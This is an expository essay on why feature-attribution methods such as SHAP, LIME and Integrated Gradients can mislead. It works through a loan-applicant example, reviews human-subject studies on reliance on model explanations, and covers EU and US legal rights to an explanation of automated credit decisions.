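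Two models are enough to prove this for a single feature. Suppose an applicant owes 30,000 and the reference applicant owes 12,000. In the first model, the prediction rises steadily from 0.62 at 12,000 to 0.80 at 30,000 and continues to rise. In the second, it also starts at 0.62 but climbs to 0.84 at 28,000, then falls, passing through 0.80 at 30,000. Completeness gives debt a share of 0.80 − 0.62 = 0.18 in both. But if the applicant pays off 1,000, her prediction drops to 0.79 under the first model and rises to 0.82 under the second. The share depends only on the outputs at 12,000 and 30,000, so it places no limit on the outputs in between. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

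Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any share a feature might receive and any way a model might behave near the case, some model has both. The model may therefore respond to small changes in a feature whose share is zero, and increasing a feature with a positive share may not increase the output. The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, which is not complete and correctly gives the effect of small enough changes.

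They also give an example in which errors are common on average. The possible models are f(x) = ax² − x, where a comes from a standard normal distribution, and the case being explained is x = 1. If the reference inputs average 0 and their squares average 0.6, the share and the slope have opposite signs in about 30% of the models. Their proposition puts the error rate between 25% and 50%, but its conditions seem too loose. A single reference input at 0.8 satisfies them, yet it gives the wrong sign in only about 2% of the models. A share is a better guide to small changes when the reference is close to the case.

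### Tests on trained networks

Models whose behavior can't be inferred from an attribution list might be rare among those that developers train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five tabular datasets, including one of credit approvals, and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained 10 networks that differed only in their random seeds, and explained each network's predictions for 20 test cases. The credit networks had an average accuracy of 80%, and the other classifiers had between 80% and 100%.

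They used the lists to judge whether increasing a feature would raise the output more than decreasing it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. To find the right answers, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, in 20 versions of each case, and recorded the outputs.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost all the experiments. On tabular data, the gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad did much better than guessing on some tasks but failed on others. On images, all the methods performed close to guessing. The paper reports these results as curves without summary numbers, so it's hard to say exactly how close to guessing they were.

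The experiment's rule for interpreting the lists may explain part of the failure. In the first task, a share above a threshold was taken to mean "increasing this feature raises the output". This rule can mislead even for the earlier linear model, in which each 1,000 of debt adds 0.01 and the average debt is 12,000. An applicant who owes 5,000 has a SHAP value of −0.07 for debt, although more debt would raise her prediction. A reader who knows the average can recover the correct slope of 0.01 per 1,000 by dividing −0.07 by −7, the difference between her debt and the average in thousands.

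The experiment did not make this correction, so it may underestimate what a careful reader could learn from SHAP. The missing correction may also be one reason why Integrated Gradients did better when the reference input had the minimum value of every feature, since none of the case's values can then be below the reference. The results still give reason for caution, because many people do read lists by their signs. The theorem covers every way of reading a list, including division. At a debt of 30,000, division would give 0.01 for both models, although one model's prediction is falling at that point.

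### Querying the model directly

If the lender can run the model again, it can easily answer the applicant's question. It changes "high debt" to "no" in her file, leaves the missed payment as it is, and gets 0.30 from model A or 0.50 from model B. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach of defining the question first and then querying the model.

Some questions require more than one run. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a small change in one feature could change the output by at least ε. If the engineer tries n random changes within a range of size δ, the sensitivity is

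1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))^n

where L is the steepest slope the model can have. A model with a limited slope can't reach ε and return to its starting value instantly, so its output must differ over a stretch of about 2ε/L, and each random change has a chance of landing there. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, that chance is 0.4, and five runs detect the effect with a probability of 92%. The specificity is 1, because an output that doesn't respond to the feature can't produce a false alarm.

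The number of runs grows quickly when several features can change together. For a watermark of ten pixels, with the same limits, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a sensitivity above 90% requires about 20,000 runs. But the theorem about attribution lists still holds for models that satisfy the limit on the slope.

Querying the model also has limits. Running it with the debt cleared doesn't show what it would predict with the debt halved, unless the model treats debt only as present or absent. Applicants usually can't run the lender's model, so they depend on the lender to run it and report the result, perhaps as a counterfactual explanation, which states a change that would have altered the decision.

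### How many models does an explanation rule out?

A list that can't answer one particular question might still provide some information about the model. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) examine this by starting with all the models that a reader considers possible. Learning that the prediction is 0.80 rules out the models that give another number. Learning the explanation then rules out those with a different explanation. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if learning it makes the set of remaining models less complex.

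They measure complexity by how well the models in a set can match random labels. The measure is called Rademacher complexity:

R_n(F) = average of max over f in F of (1/n) Σ σ_i f(x_i)

Here F is the set of models, x_1 to x_n are random cases, and each σ_i is +1 or −1 with equal probability. If the remaining models can match random labels as well as before, the explanation has hardly narrowed down what the model does with other cases.

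An explanation that rules out some models can still be inadequate. A decision tree's prediction is constant within each final group, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A gradient of zero rules out only the trees that have a boundary exactly at the applicant's values, and the remaining trees are as varied as before. The explanation "The model returned 0.80 because it returned 0.80" is perfectly accurate but rules out no models beyond those already ruled out by the prediction itself.

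The list for the loan table is informative by this definition. A reader who knows only the 0.80 has three unknown entries. The list fixes one of them at 0.10 and shows that the other two differ by 0.10, which leaves one unknown number. But that number determines whether clearing the debt is enough, so an informative list can still leave the applicant's question unanswered. Günther and colleagues therefore describe informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

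For larger sets of models, common explanations can fail to meet even this modest requirement. The table includes anchors, which are rules such as "refuse if debt is high and a payment is missed". Each anchor is reported with the share of matching cases that get the same decision.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| gradient | any differentiable function | the slope is limited and also changes slowly |
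| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth is limited |
| anchor with exceptions | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth is limited, or the rule has no exceptions |
| counterfactual that is merely some case with a different decision | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | the tree's depth is limited, or no closer case gets a different decision |

A reader can't infer a model's general trend from its gradient at one point, because the gradient describes only an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of that point. Suppose a model follows a straight line with a slope of 0.01 per 1,000 of debt, except for tiny waves that never move it more than 0.001 from the line. If the waves are short enough, the slope at a given point can be anywhere between −0.09 and 0.11. Limiting the steepness alone doesn't help, because the slope could still change abruptly just beyond the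 applicant's case.

SHAP averages the model's outputs over much more of the data, so its failure is more surprising. With independent replacement, an applicant's SHAP values depend on the average prediction and on the outputs for cases that share at least one exact value with hers. If features such as income vary continuously, other applicants will almost never share one of these values. A deep enough tree can put each of those applicants in a tiny final group and give them any prediction without changing her SHAP values. This argument is weaker for ordinary loan files, where many features have only two possible values and the same round sums of money recur.

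The same negative result holds for additive models whose terms are deep trees, although SHAP describes these models exactly. A SHAP value might correctly show that a debt of 30,000 adds 0.18 compared with the average, but the term could take any value at 30,001. The 0.18 may be enough for someone who wants only an account of her own prediction. Günther and colleagues reply to this objection that nobody can judge an explanation method from isolated cases. Their reply seems right for anyone who wants to use the list to audit the model or change the outcome, since both involve other cases.

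The developer can supply the missing information by guaranteeing either that the model is simple, for example a tree with at most three questions on any path, or that the explanation holds for a whole region. Suppose the bank certifies that, for debts between 25,000 and 35,000 with the rest of the file unchanged, the slope stays between 0.008 and 0.012 per 1,000. An applicant who owes 30,000 can then conclude that paying off 5,000 would lower her prediction by 0.04 to 0.06.

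### High scores for irrelevant features

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) raise a different objection to SHAP in *Explainability is NOT a Game*. They call a set of features sufficient if fixing those features at their present values guarantees the model's decision, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to a sufficient set that would no longer be sufficient if any feature were removed, and irrelevant otherwise.

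One of Marques-Silva and Huang's examples has four yes/no features. We can read it as a model that sends a loan application to a human reviewer if the applicant has no guarantor and exactly one of three documents is missing. Consider an applicant with no guarantor and no missing documents. The model doesn't send her application for review, and it wouldn't if she had a guarantor either, because her documents are complete. The three documents are therefore relevant and the guarantor is irrelevant. Yet in the exact Shapley values, computed by averaging over all combinations of the unknown features, the lack of a guarantor gets +0.172 and each document gets −0.120, so the irrelevant feature has the largest attribution in absolute value.

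The lack of a guarantor gets this credit because it raises the proportion of applications sent for review while some of the other documents are still unknown. The model sends 3 of the 16 possible combinations for review, a proportion of 0.1875. All 3 lack a guarantor, so the proportion among the eight combinations without one is 0.375. The lack of a guarantor therefore adds 0.1875 if it enters first. It adds 0.25 if it enters second or third and nothing if it enters last, for an average of 0.172.

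A defender of SHAP can reply that the shares correctly answer a different question, namely how the expected output moves from an average of 0.1875 to the applicant's 0, and that not having a guarantor does push it upwards along the way. The dummy axiom doesn't require the guarantor's share to be zero, because the guarantor affects the output for other applicants. The share would be zero if the reference input were an otherwise identical applicant with a guarantor. This defends the calculation, but a reader who assumes that the feature with the largest number matters most for the decision will still be misled.

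How often this happens depends on whether we count functions or cases. Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 yes/no functions of four yes/no features, leaving out the two that always give the same answer. In 61.72% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one case. Each function has 16 cases, and across all functions this happened in about 10% of cases. An irrelevant feature had the largest share, as in the guarantor example, in 0.16% of cases. These percentages count every function equally, including many erratic ones that training on real data would be unlikely to produce.

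Other papers in this series respond to further objections. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such functions exist for larger numbers of features, so the problem isn't confined to tiny examples. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers the objection that there are other definitions of Shapley values by saying that it uses the established one from Lundberg and Lee. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) acknowledges that some earlier counterexamples could seem artificial because they treated class labels as numbers. It extends the criticism to many more yes/no classifiers and to models that predict quantities.

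Some of the critics would keep Shapley's rule. *The Explanation Game* (2025) rejects the existing SHAP scores for uses that demand rigour but proposes a new definition, and *towards trustable shap scores* (2025) also changes the value function. For instance, v(S) could be 1 if the features in S guarantee the decision and 0 if they don't. In the guarantor example, each document would then get a score of 1/3 and the guarantor would get 0.

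This repair doesn't help the refused applicant, because the same value function gives debt and the missed payment 0.50 each under both model A and model B. The sufficient sets are more useful to her. Under model A, only the two problems together guarantee a refusal, so solving either one is enough. Under model B, each problem guarantees a refusal on its own, so she has to solve both. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) still regards such logic-based methods as the rigorous alternative. However, checking that a decision holds for every possible value of the remaining features can take far too much computation for a large model.

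### Do worst cases matter in practice?

The negative results for SHAP apply to trees of unlimited depth, which no lender uses, so they may not matter for real loan models. The positive result for limited depth may be of little use for these models either. The proof that SHAP is informative for a tree of depth K uses at least 2^K cases, which is 32 for a depth of five. But a forest of 500 trees with up to five questions each can be rewritten as a single tree with up to 2,500 questions on a path, and a depth of 2,500 requires more cases than any bank will ever have. The list may therefore be technically informative about the forest while barely narrowing down its behaviour. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they establish only whether there is any information, not how much.

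The blog post *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023) describes a similar pattern, in which guarantees apply to simple settings, where people least need an explanation. This seems broadly right about guarantees, but a method without one can still be useful. SHAP and Integrated Gradients beat a random ranking in the removal test on hospital records. That test is closer to what these methods calculate than the effect of a small change in one feature is. So a list may be a reasonable guide to which inputs to examine first, even when it can't be used to predict the effect of changing them.

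The harm a misleading list can do also depends on who relies on it. A developer looking for faults loses little, because she can change the feature and run the model again. An applicant could lose much more if she spends a year paying off a debt because it was on her list. A supplier can also make lists look harmless, so an auditor shouldn't accept a harmless-looking list as proof that a model is fair.

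### From the model to the world

Even a complete account of a model may not explain why people default, as the earlier case of job loss showed. The model may describe the data badly, and even an accurate description of the data may not identify causes.

Models A and B show how the data can leave a model's behaviour undetermined. If nearly all of a bank's past borrowers had either both problems or neither, the two models would fit its records about equally well. They differ mainly in their predictions for borrowers with only one problem, and the bank has records of very few. An analyst who trained only model A might report that debt matters little without a missed payment, and another who trained only model B would disagree.

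Wang and colleagues tested this kind of inference with data simulated from linear formulas, so they knew each feature's true effect. They trained accurate models on the data and checked whether SHAP and LIME gave the features the right signs and order and identified the most important ones. The explanations typically failed to match the true effects, and did worse as the number of features grew. This happened even when the features were independent and the model had all the relevant ones.

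One cause is that SHAP multiplies a feature's effect by the applicant's distance from the average, as with the applicant who owed 5,000. Dividing by that distance brought the SHAP values closer to the true effects. Averaging the explanations of several accurate models also showed promise, but combining SHAP with LIME did not help. None removed the problem entirely.

Even a correct effect in this sense is only an association. Suppose 70% of borrowers who have lost their jobs default, compared with 10% of the others, and debt makes no difference. Suppose also that 80% of borrowers with high debt have lost their jobs, compared with 20% of those with low debt. The default rate is then

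high debt: 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.58

low debt: 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.22

A bank that records only debt could train a perfectly calibrated model with these two predictions. SHAP would attribute +0.36 to high debt, relative to a borrower with low debt. This attribution is exact for the model, and querying the model would confirm it. But if a charity paid off everyone's debts, defaults would not fall, because job loss causes them and the borrowers would still be out of work.

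To find out whether debt causes defaults, the bank could pay off the debts of a random half of its indebted borrowers and compare the two halves' default rates. Causal variants of Shapley values also depend on outside knowledge about causes. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), by Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, lists the need for causal reasoning among the complications of repairing Shapley-based measures.

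Mistaking a change in the model's prediction for a change in the borrower's risk can also harm the lender. If the charity pays off a borrower's high debt, her predicted probability of default falls from 0.58 to 0.22. This is below the lender's threshold of 0.35, so the lender grants the loan, even though borrowers like her would still default 58% of the time.

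## Do probabilities and attribution lists help people make better decisions?

A bank might show the attribution list to its own staff as well as to applicants. Suppose a loan officer can overrule the model. The bank tests her on 100 past applications whose outcomes it knows, showing her only the model's advice, which is right for 80 of them. It then tests her on similar applications, showing her both the advice and an attribution list.

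| | Advice only | Advice and list |
|---|---|---|
| follows the model when it is right (out of 80) | 72 | 76 |
| overrules the model when it is wrong (out of 20) | 8 | 4 |
| agrees with the model (out of 100) | 84 | 92 |
| decides correctly (out of 100) | 80 | 80 |

With the list, she agrees with the model more often, and she would probably say she trusts it more. But she doesn't make more correct decisions, because the extra bad advice she follows cancels out the extra good advice.

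Appropriate reliance means following a model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong, but many studies measure something else. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, the model's influence on what a person does. Agreement with the model is a rough measure of reliance because it includes decisions the person would have made anyway. Other studies test whether people can predict the model's output or notice its errors.

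An explanation that does well on one measure may not do well on another. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that a SHAP-based report "increases trust" in a model's prediction. The survey only collected opinions, so it can't show whether the reports improved diagnoses. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* found that nurses who looked at SHAP explanations more often were more satisfied (a correlation of 0.46 among 156 nurses). But satisfied nurses may have been more willing to look, and the study did not test whether nurses understood the explanations.

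### A confidence score compared with SHAP

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) compared the two kinds of information directly. Participants recruited online predicted whether people in a 1994 census earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw eight facts about each person, such as age, occupation and marital status. After 20 practice cases, they judged 40 more, making their own prediction first and then choosing between it and the model's. They earned 5 cents for each correct answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one. The 40 cases were spread evenly over five levels of model confidence, from barely above 50% to nearly 100%.

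The first experiment had 72 participants, nine in each of eight conditions. Half of them saw a confidence score, which showed how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that the model was well calibrated. Participants who saw the score chose the model's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, but not when it was lower. The choices of participants who didn't see the score hardly depended on the model's confidence.

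The score therefore made people's trust more appropriate, but it didn't make their final answers significantly more accurate. Participants alone were right in 65% of cases and the model in 75%. The cases where the model's confidence was low were also hard for people, so when they distrusted its prediction, they had no better answer of their own.

In the second experiment, nine new participants saw a bar chart of SHAP values instead of the score. Zhang and colleagues compared them with nine people from the first experiment who had seen the score and nine who had seen only the prediction. When people in the SHAP group disagreed with the model, they switched to its answer about as often whatever its confidence, and not significantly more often than the group that saw only the prediction (p = 0.66). The group that saw the score switched significantly more often than either of the other groups.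 Final accuracy did not differ significantly among the three groups.

Participants could have estimated the model's confidence from the SHAP chart, since the model is unsure when the bars for higher and lower income nearly cancel. Zhang and colleagues suspect that people instead checked whether the longest bars made sense. Being married was often the main reason for predicting a high income, and that reason seems sensible whether or not the model is confident.

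With nine people per group, the experiment could detect only large effects. It gives some reason to think a SHAP chart is a poor substitute for a confidence score, but it can't rule out that such charts affect decisions.

### Larger early experiments

Several earlier studies had found that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the model in those studies was more accurate on its own than people were, even with its help. In one study, people detected fake hotel reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the model, while the model alone detected them 87% of the time. People would have done best by copying the model, so anything that made them agree with it more was likely to make them more accurate.

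The loan officer example shows the same effect. With the list, she followed 95% of the good advice instead of 90%, and overruled 20% of the bad advice instead of 40%. If the model were right in 95 of 100 cases, these changes would raise her expected number of correct decisions from 87.5 to about 91. The list would look useful, although she would get 95 right without it by always following the model.

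Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the model was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 participants, about 100 per condition, to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. For the reviews, some participants saw the model's answer with its confidence, and others also saw the words that LIME identified as most influential.

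On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, better than either alone. People who also saw LIME's highlights were right 88% of the time, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.24). The results were similar for the books and the LSAT questions, where experts wrote the explanations.

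On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the model's answer helped people when the answer was right and hurt them when it was wrong. But on the book reviews, highlights improved accuracy by about 5% when the model was wrong. Most of its errors there were easy to spot, which may have made people wary.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) looked more closely at whether people notice errors. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and only some participants saw its coefficients. Those who saw the two-feature model's coefficients were the best at predicting its output, but they followed its predictions no more closely than participants who saw an eight-feature model without its coefficients.

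The last apartment in the first experiment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its estimate was too high. Participants who could see the model's coefficients corrected this error less than those who couldn't. A repeat with lower prices had the same result. In the fourth experiment, some participants also saw a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and among them the difference essentially disappeared. The coefficients had probably distracted people from noticing that the apartment was unusual.

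These displays showed the exact formula rather than an attribution list, so an inaccurate explanation can't explain the result. More complicated formulas are also harder to use. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) found in a study of 1,000 people that participants became less accurate at working out a model's output as the number of operations increased.

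### What newer studies have found

The broadest recent evidence is a meta-analysis of 27 articles on classification tasks by Haag (2026), *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. People who saw a model's prediction and an explanation did better on average than people with no help, in studies with 4,589 participants. They did only slightly better on average than people who saw the prediction alone, in studies with 7,706 participants. The type of explanation (feature attributions, counterfactuals or similar examples) made no significant difference.

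Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true average may be even smaller. An average near zero can also result from explanations helping in some settings and doing harm in others.

The difference between the two comparisons matters when reading medical research. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found that explanations increased clinicians' trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments and that 23 of 34 studies reported better diagnostic performance. Most of the 34 studies compared results before and after, or measured how often clinicians agreed with the model. In one study, neurosurgical diagnoses improved from 82.5% to 88.5% correct with AI assistance that included SmoothGrad heat maps. Because the maps were only part of the assistance, we can't credit them with the whole improvement.

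Nicolson and colleagues measured the effects of predictions and explanations separately. Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated the age of fetuses from 65 ultrasound images in each of three stages. Their average error was 23.5 days without the model, 15.7 days with its predictions, and 14.3 days when they also saw explanations that compared parts of each image with training images. Only the first improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.6 for the second). The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so most of the clinicians would probably have done better by accepting its estimates.

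The study counted reliance as appropriate if a clinician relied on the model when its estimate was better than her own, or did not when it was worse. Reliance was appropriate in 65.8% of cases without explanations and 69.2% with them, again not a significant difference. The effect of explanations varied widely between clinicians. One clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% with explanations, and another's fell from 97% to 69%. Those who called the explanations helpful tended to improve, but nothing the researchers had recorded beforehand predicted who they would be. The study had only ten participants, so these patterns need confirmation.

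Explanations written by language models can be more persuasive than a chart. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants relied on the AI more when its predictions came with explanations, but much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong. Their overall accuracy hardly changed. This pattern comes from an exploratory analysis, so it is less certain, but it agrees with what Bansal and colleagues found six years earlier.

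Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people visual puzzles and revealed the AI's help in steps. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when participants saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same, at 48.8%, when they saw an explanation. Their confidence hardly changed after the answer but rose after the explanation. An earlier experiment, *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), found no evidence that explanations raised confidence beyond the effect of the AI's prediction. Whether explanations raise confidence may therefore depend on the task or the display.

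A second experiment used harder puzzles and 100 new participants, 20 per condition. Those without help got 24.6% right, while those who saw the AI's answer got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding a heat map, a written explanation or the probability of each possible answer made no significant difference. Participants who saw the probabilities got the most right on average, and they corrected 37.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 16.2% for those who read explanations by a language model. But the differences in error correction across all the conditions fell just short of significance (p = 0.055).

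Cohen and colleagues also calculated how accurate the group with probabilities would have been if a program had chosen between the AI's answer and the participant's. The program would accept the AI's answer when the gap between the two highest probabilities was large, and otherwise keep the participant's. This would have raised the group's accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. The calculation reused that group's answers, so the rule needs testing on new people, but the result suggests that a simple rule may use probabilities better than people do.

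### Would an expert notice a faulty model?

Data scientists use attributions differently, to decide whether a model is fit for use. Expertise doesn't necessarily protect them from trusting a model too much. Bansal and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which explanations led data scientists to overtrust models they were considering for deployment, although the study measured trust by asking them for ratings.

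The classifier that recognised wolves by the snow, which developers often cite as proof that explanations expose such faults, relied on a cue that is easy to see and easy to check for once suspected. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether people can also find a fault they don't already suspect. They trained some image classifiers to rely on an irrelevant cue, such as a small tag in the picture, and others not to. Then they asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Only some participants received a warning about possible irrelevant cues. The table gives the median ratings, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

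| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| scores for chosen concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the faulty model. Only people who had received a warning and saw concept scores gave it a median rating below the middle of the scale. Concept scores measure how strongly a model responds to a concept that the analyst has chosen in advance, so the analyst must already suspect the right cue. People who saw heat maps rated the faulty model 3, a point lower than people who saw no explanation, but that rating would be unlikely to stop a hospital from buying the model.

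The researchers also examined the maps themselves, using X-rays with an added hospital tag. The maps for faulty models generally highlighted the tag, but those for sound models often gave it weight too, so a highlighted tag did not prove that the model relied on it. If an engineer looks only at images without a tag, the maps have no tag to highlight. A blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it.

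*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may reveal unsuspected cues after all, and proposes a score to compare how well they do this. The score can show that an explanation contains a sign of the fault, but finding out whether a busy engineer would notice it requires an experiment with people.

### Are the tasks and displays to blame?

Defenders of explanations can reply that these experiments used the wrong tasks, because even a perfect explanation can't help people correct a model if they have no information that it lacks. Zhang and colleagues tried to test this by telling some participants about marital status while withholding it from the model. The extra information made no significant difference to trust and didn't make the final answers more accurate overall. But the model was nearly as accurate without that feature (83% instead of 84%), so the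 participants' advantage was small. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, people did have something to contribute, since they and the model together did better than either alone, but explanations still produced no measurable further improvement.

Another reply is that people need practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025) argues that researchers have paid too little attention to learning. Zhang and colleagues and Bansal and colleagues both told participants after each case whether they had been right, so a complete lack of feedback can't explain the null results. But their sessions lasted half an hour or less, and a loan officer might use the same display for years.

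Better displays are also possible, and the note about the unusual apartment shows that a small change can matter. Bansal and colleagues tried highlighting the evidence for both possible answers when the model was unsure. They also tried having an expert, rather than LIME, choose the highlights. Neither change significantly improved accuracy.

The best evidence for the defenders comes from a third experiment by Cohen and colleagues, in which 80 people each answered ten LSAT questions. The AI answered 60% of the questions correctly.

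| Shown with the AI's answer | Followed it when it was right | Corrected it when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

ChatGPT-5's explanations improved both parts of appropriate reliance, and only the group that read them did better than the AI alone. Even this group corrected fewer than half of the AI's errors. With 20 people per group, the size of the gain is uncertain, but the gain was statistically significant and large enough to take seriously.

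One possible reason is that readers can check an argument about a logic question against the question itself. If the AI's answer is wrong, its argument may contain a visible mistake. An attribution list doesn't offer this kind of check. Suppose two applicants both have high debt and a missed payment, but only one would repay. Both get the same probability and the same list. The list describes the model's calculation equally accurately for both, so it can't help the loan officer tell which one the model is wrong about. She would need information the model lacks, such as whether they still have jobs.

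An attribution list might be more useful for finding mistakes in the inputs, but none of the experiments described here tested this. A bank could test it by adding false entries, such as a missed payment that never happened, to copies of some old files and giving the attribution list to a random half of the loan officers reviewing them. It could then count how many false entries each group finds and how often each group wrongly questions a correct entry.

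## What explanation does the law require, and what can be given besides an attribution list?

European and American law both entitle some refused applicants to an explanation. Neither requires SHAP, LIME or any other specific method, so a lender has to work out whether an attribution list is enough and what else it could offer.

### A refused phone contract in Vienna

In the leading European case, a phone company refused a €10-a-month mobile contract to a woman known in the proceedings as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy enough. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The agency told CK her score, which indicated very good credit and so didn't fit the refusal, and said that it had given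 equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her. When the Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to provide meaningful information about the logic, it replied that anything further was a trade secret.

An Austrian court ruled for CK in 2019, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough. CK sued again, and the new court asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert said CK should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the intervals within which different data got the same value. To let her check this information, the agency would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

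The Austrian court then referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation. They can demand to know "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. The judges derived this from the right to contest an automated decision, which is of little use to somebody who doesn't know the reasons for the decision.

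The explanation must be concise and intelligible enough, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this right. A bank that sent the refused applicant a complete and correct printout of its 500 decision trees would therefore fail to comply. The court held that a model's complexity doesn't relieve a company of the duty to explain.

The explanation must also cover the principles "actually applied", so the agency has to explain the assessment that led to the refusal, including why its result differed from the score it sent CK. This could be a problem for a lender that relies on LIME, because if LIME's formula imitates the model badly near the applicant's case, it probably doesn't describe the principles actually applied to her.

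The Court of Justice of the European Union also suggested that, for profiling of this kind, the Austrian court could accept as sufficient an explanation of how far a change in CK's data would have led to a different result, though it didn't make this a fixed requirement. An attribution list doesn't contain this information. The applicant's list was the same for models A and B, but their results differed once she cleared her debt.

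Trade secrets can limit what the applicant sees, but the company can't decide this alone. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. An Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so it may not help an applicant whose file a loan officer genuinely reviewed. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has no such restriction. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person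 considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, and it must be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III. The law firm CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), which Microsoft promoted, names credit scoring as one of the listed uses.

Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) argued that Article 86 may therefore add little to the GDPR. The later judgment in CK's case strengthens that argument for fully automated refusals. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the consumer organisation BEUC wants Article 86 explanations to be good enough for people to challenge a decision. The court gave the GDPR right the same purpose.

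Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed important parts of the AI Act in July 2026, but not this article. The amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and makes no exception for Article 86.

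However, the Omnibus did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. An applicant could argue that credit scoring is already listed in Annex III, so she already has the right. A lender could reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply.

Another provision seems to favour the lender. For a high-risk system on the market before the new date, "this Regulation" applies to operators, including companies that use the system, only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, the provision would also exempt today's credit models from Article 86, possibly permanently. CMS reads the exemption as covering only the postponed sections, which don't include Article 86. A lender that retrains its model every few months would also need to know whether retraining counts as a significant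 change.

EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights groups, objects that the exemption gives companies a reason to market their systems before the deadline. For now, an applicant refused by a fully automated system has a much stronger claim under the GDPR.

### Specific reasons in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. A lender can send the reasons at once or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the statement of reasons to be specific and to indicate the principal ones. According to the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must also "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

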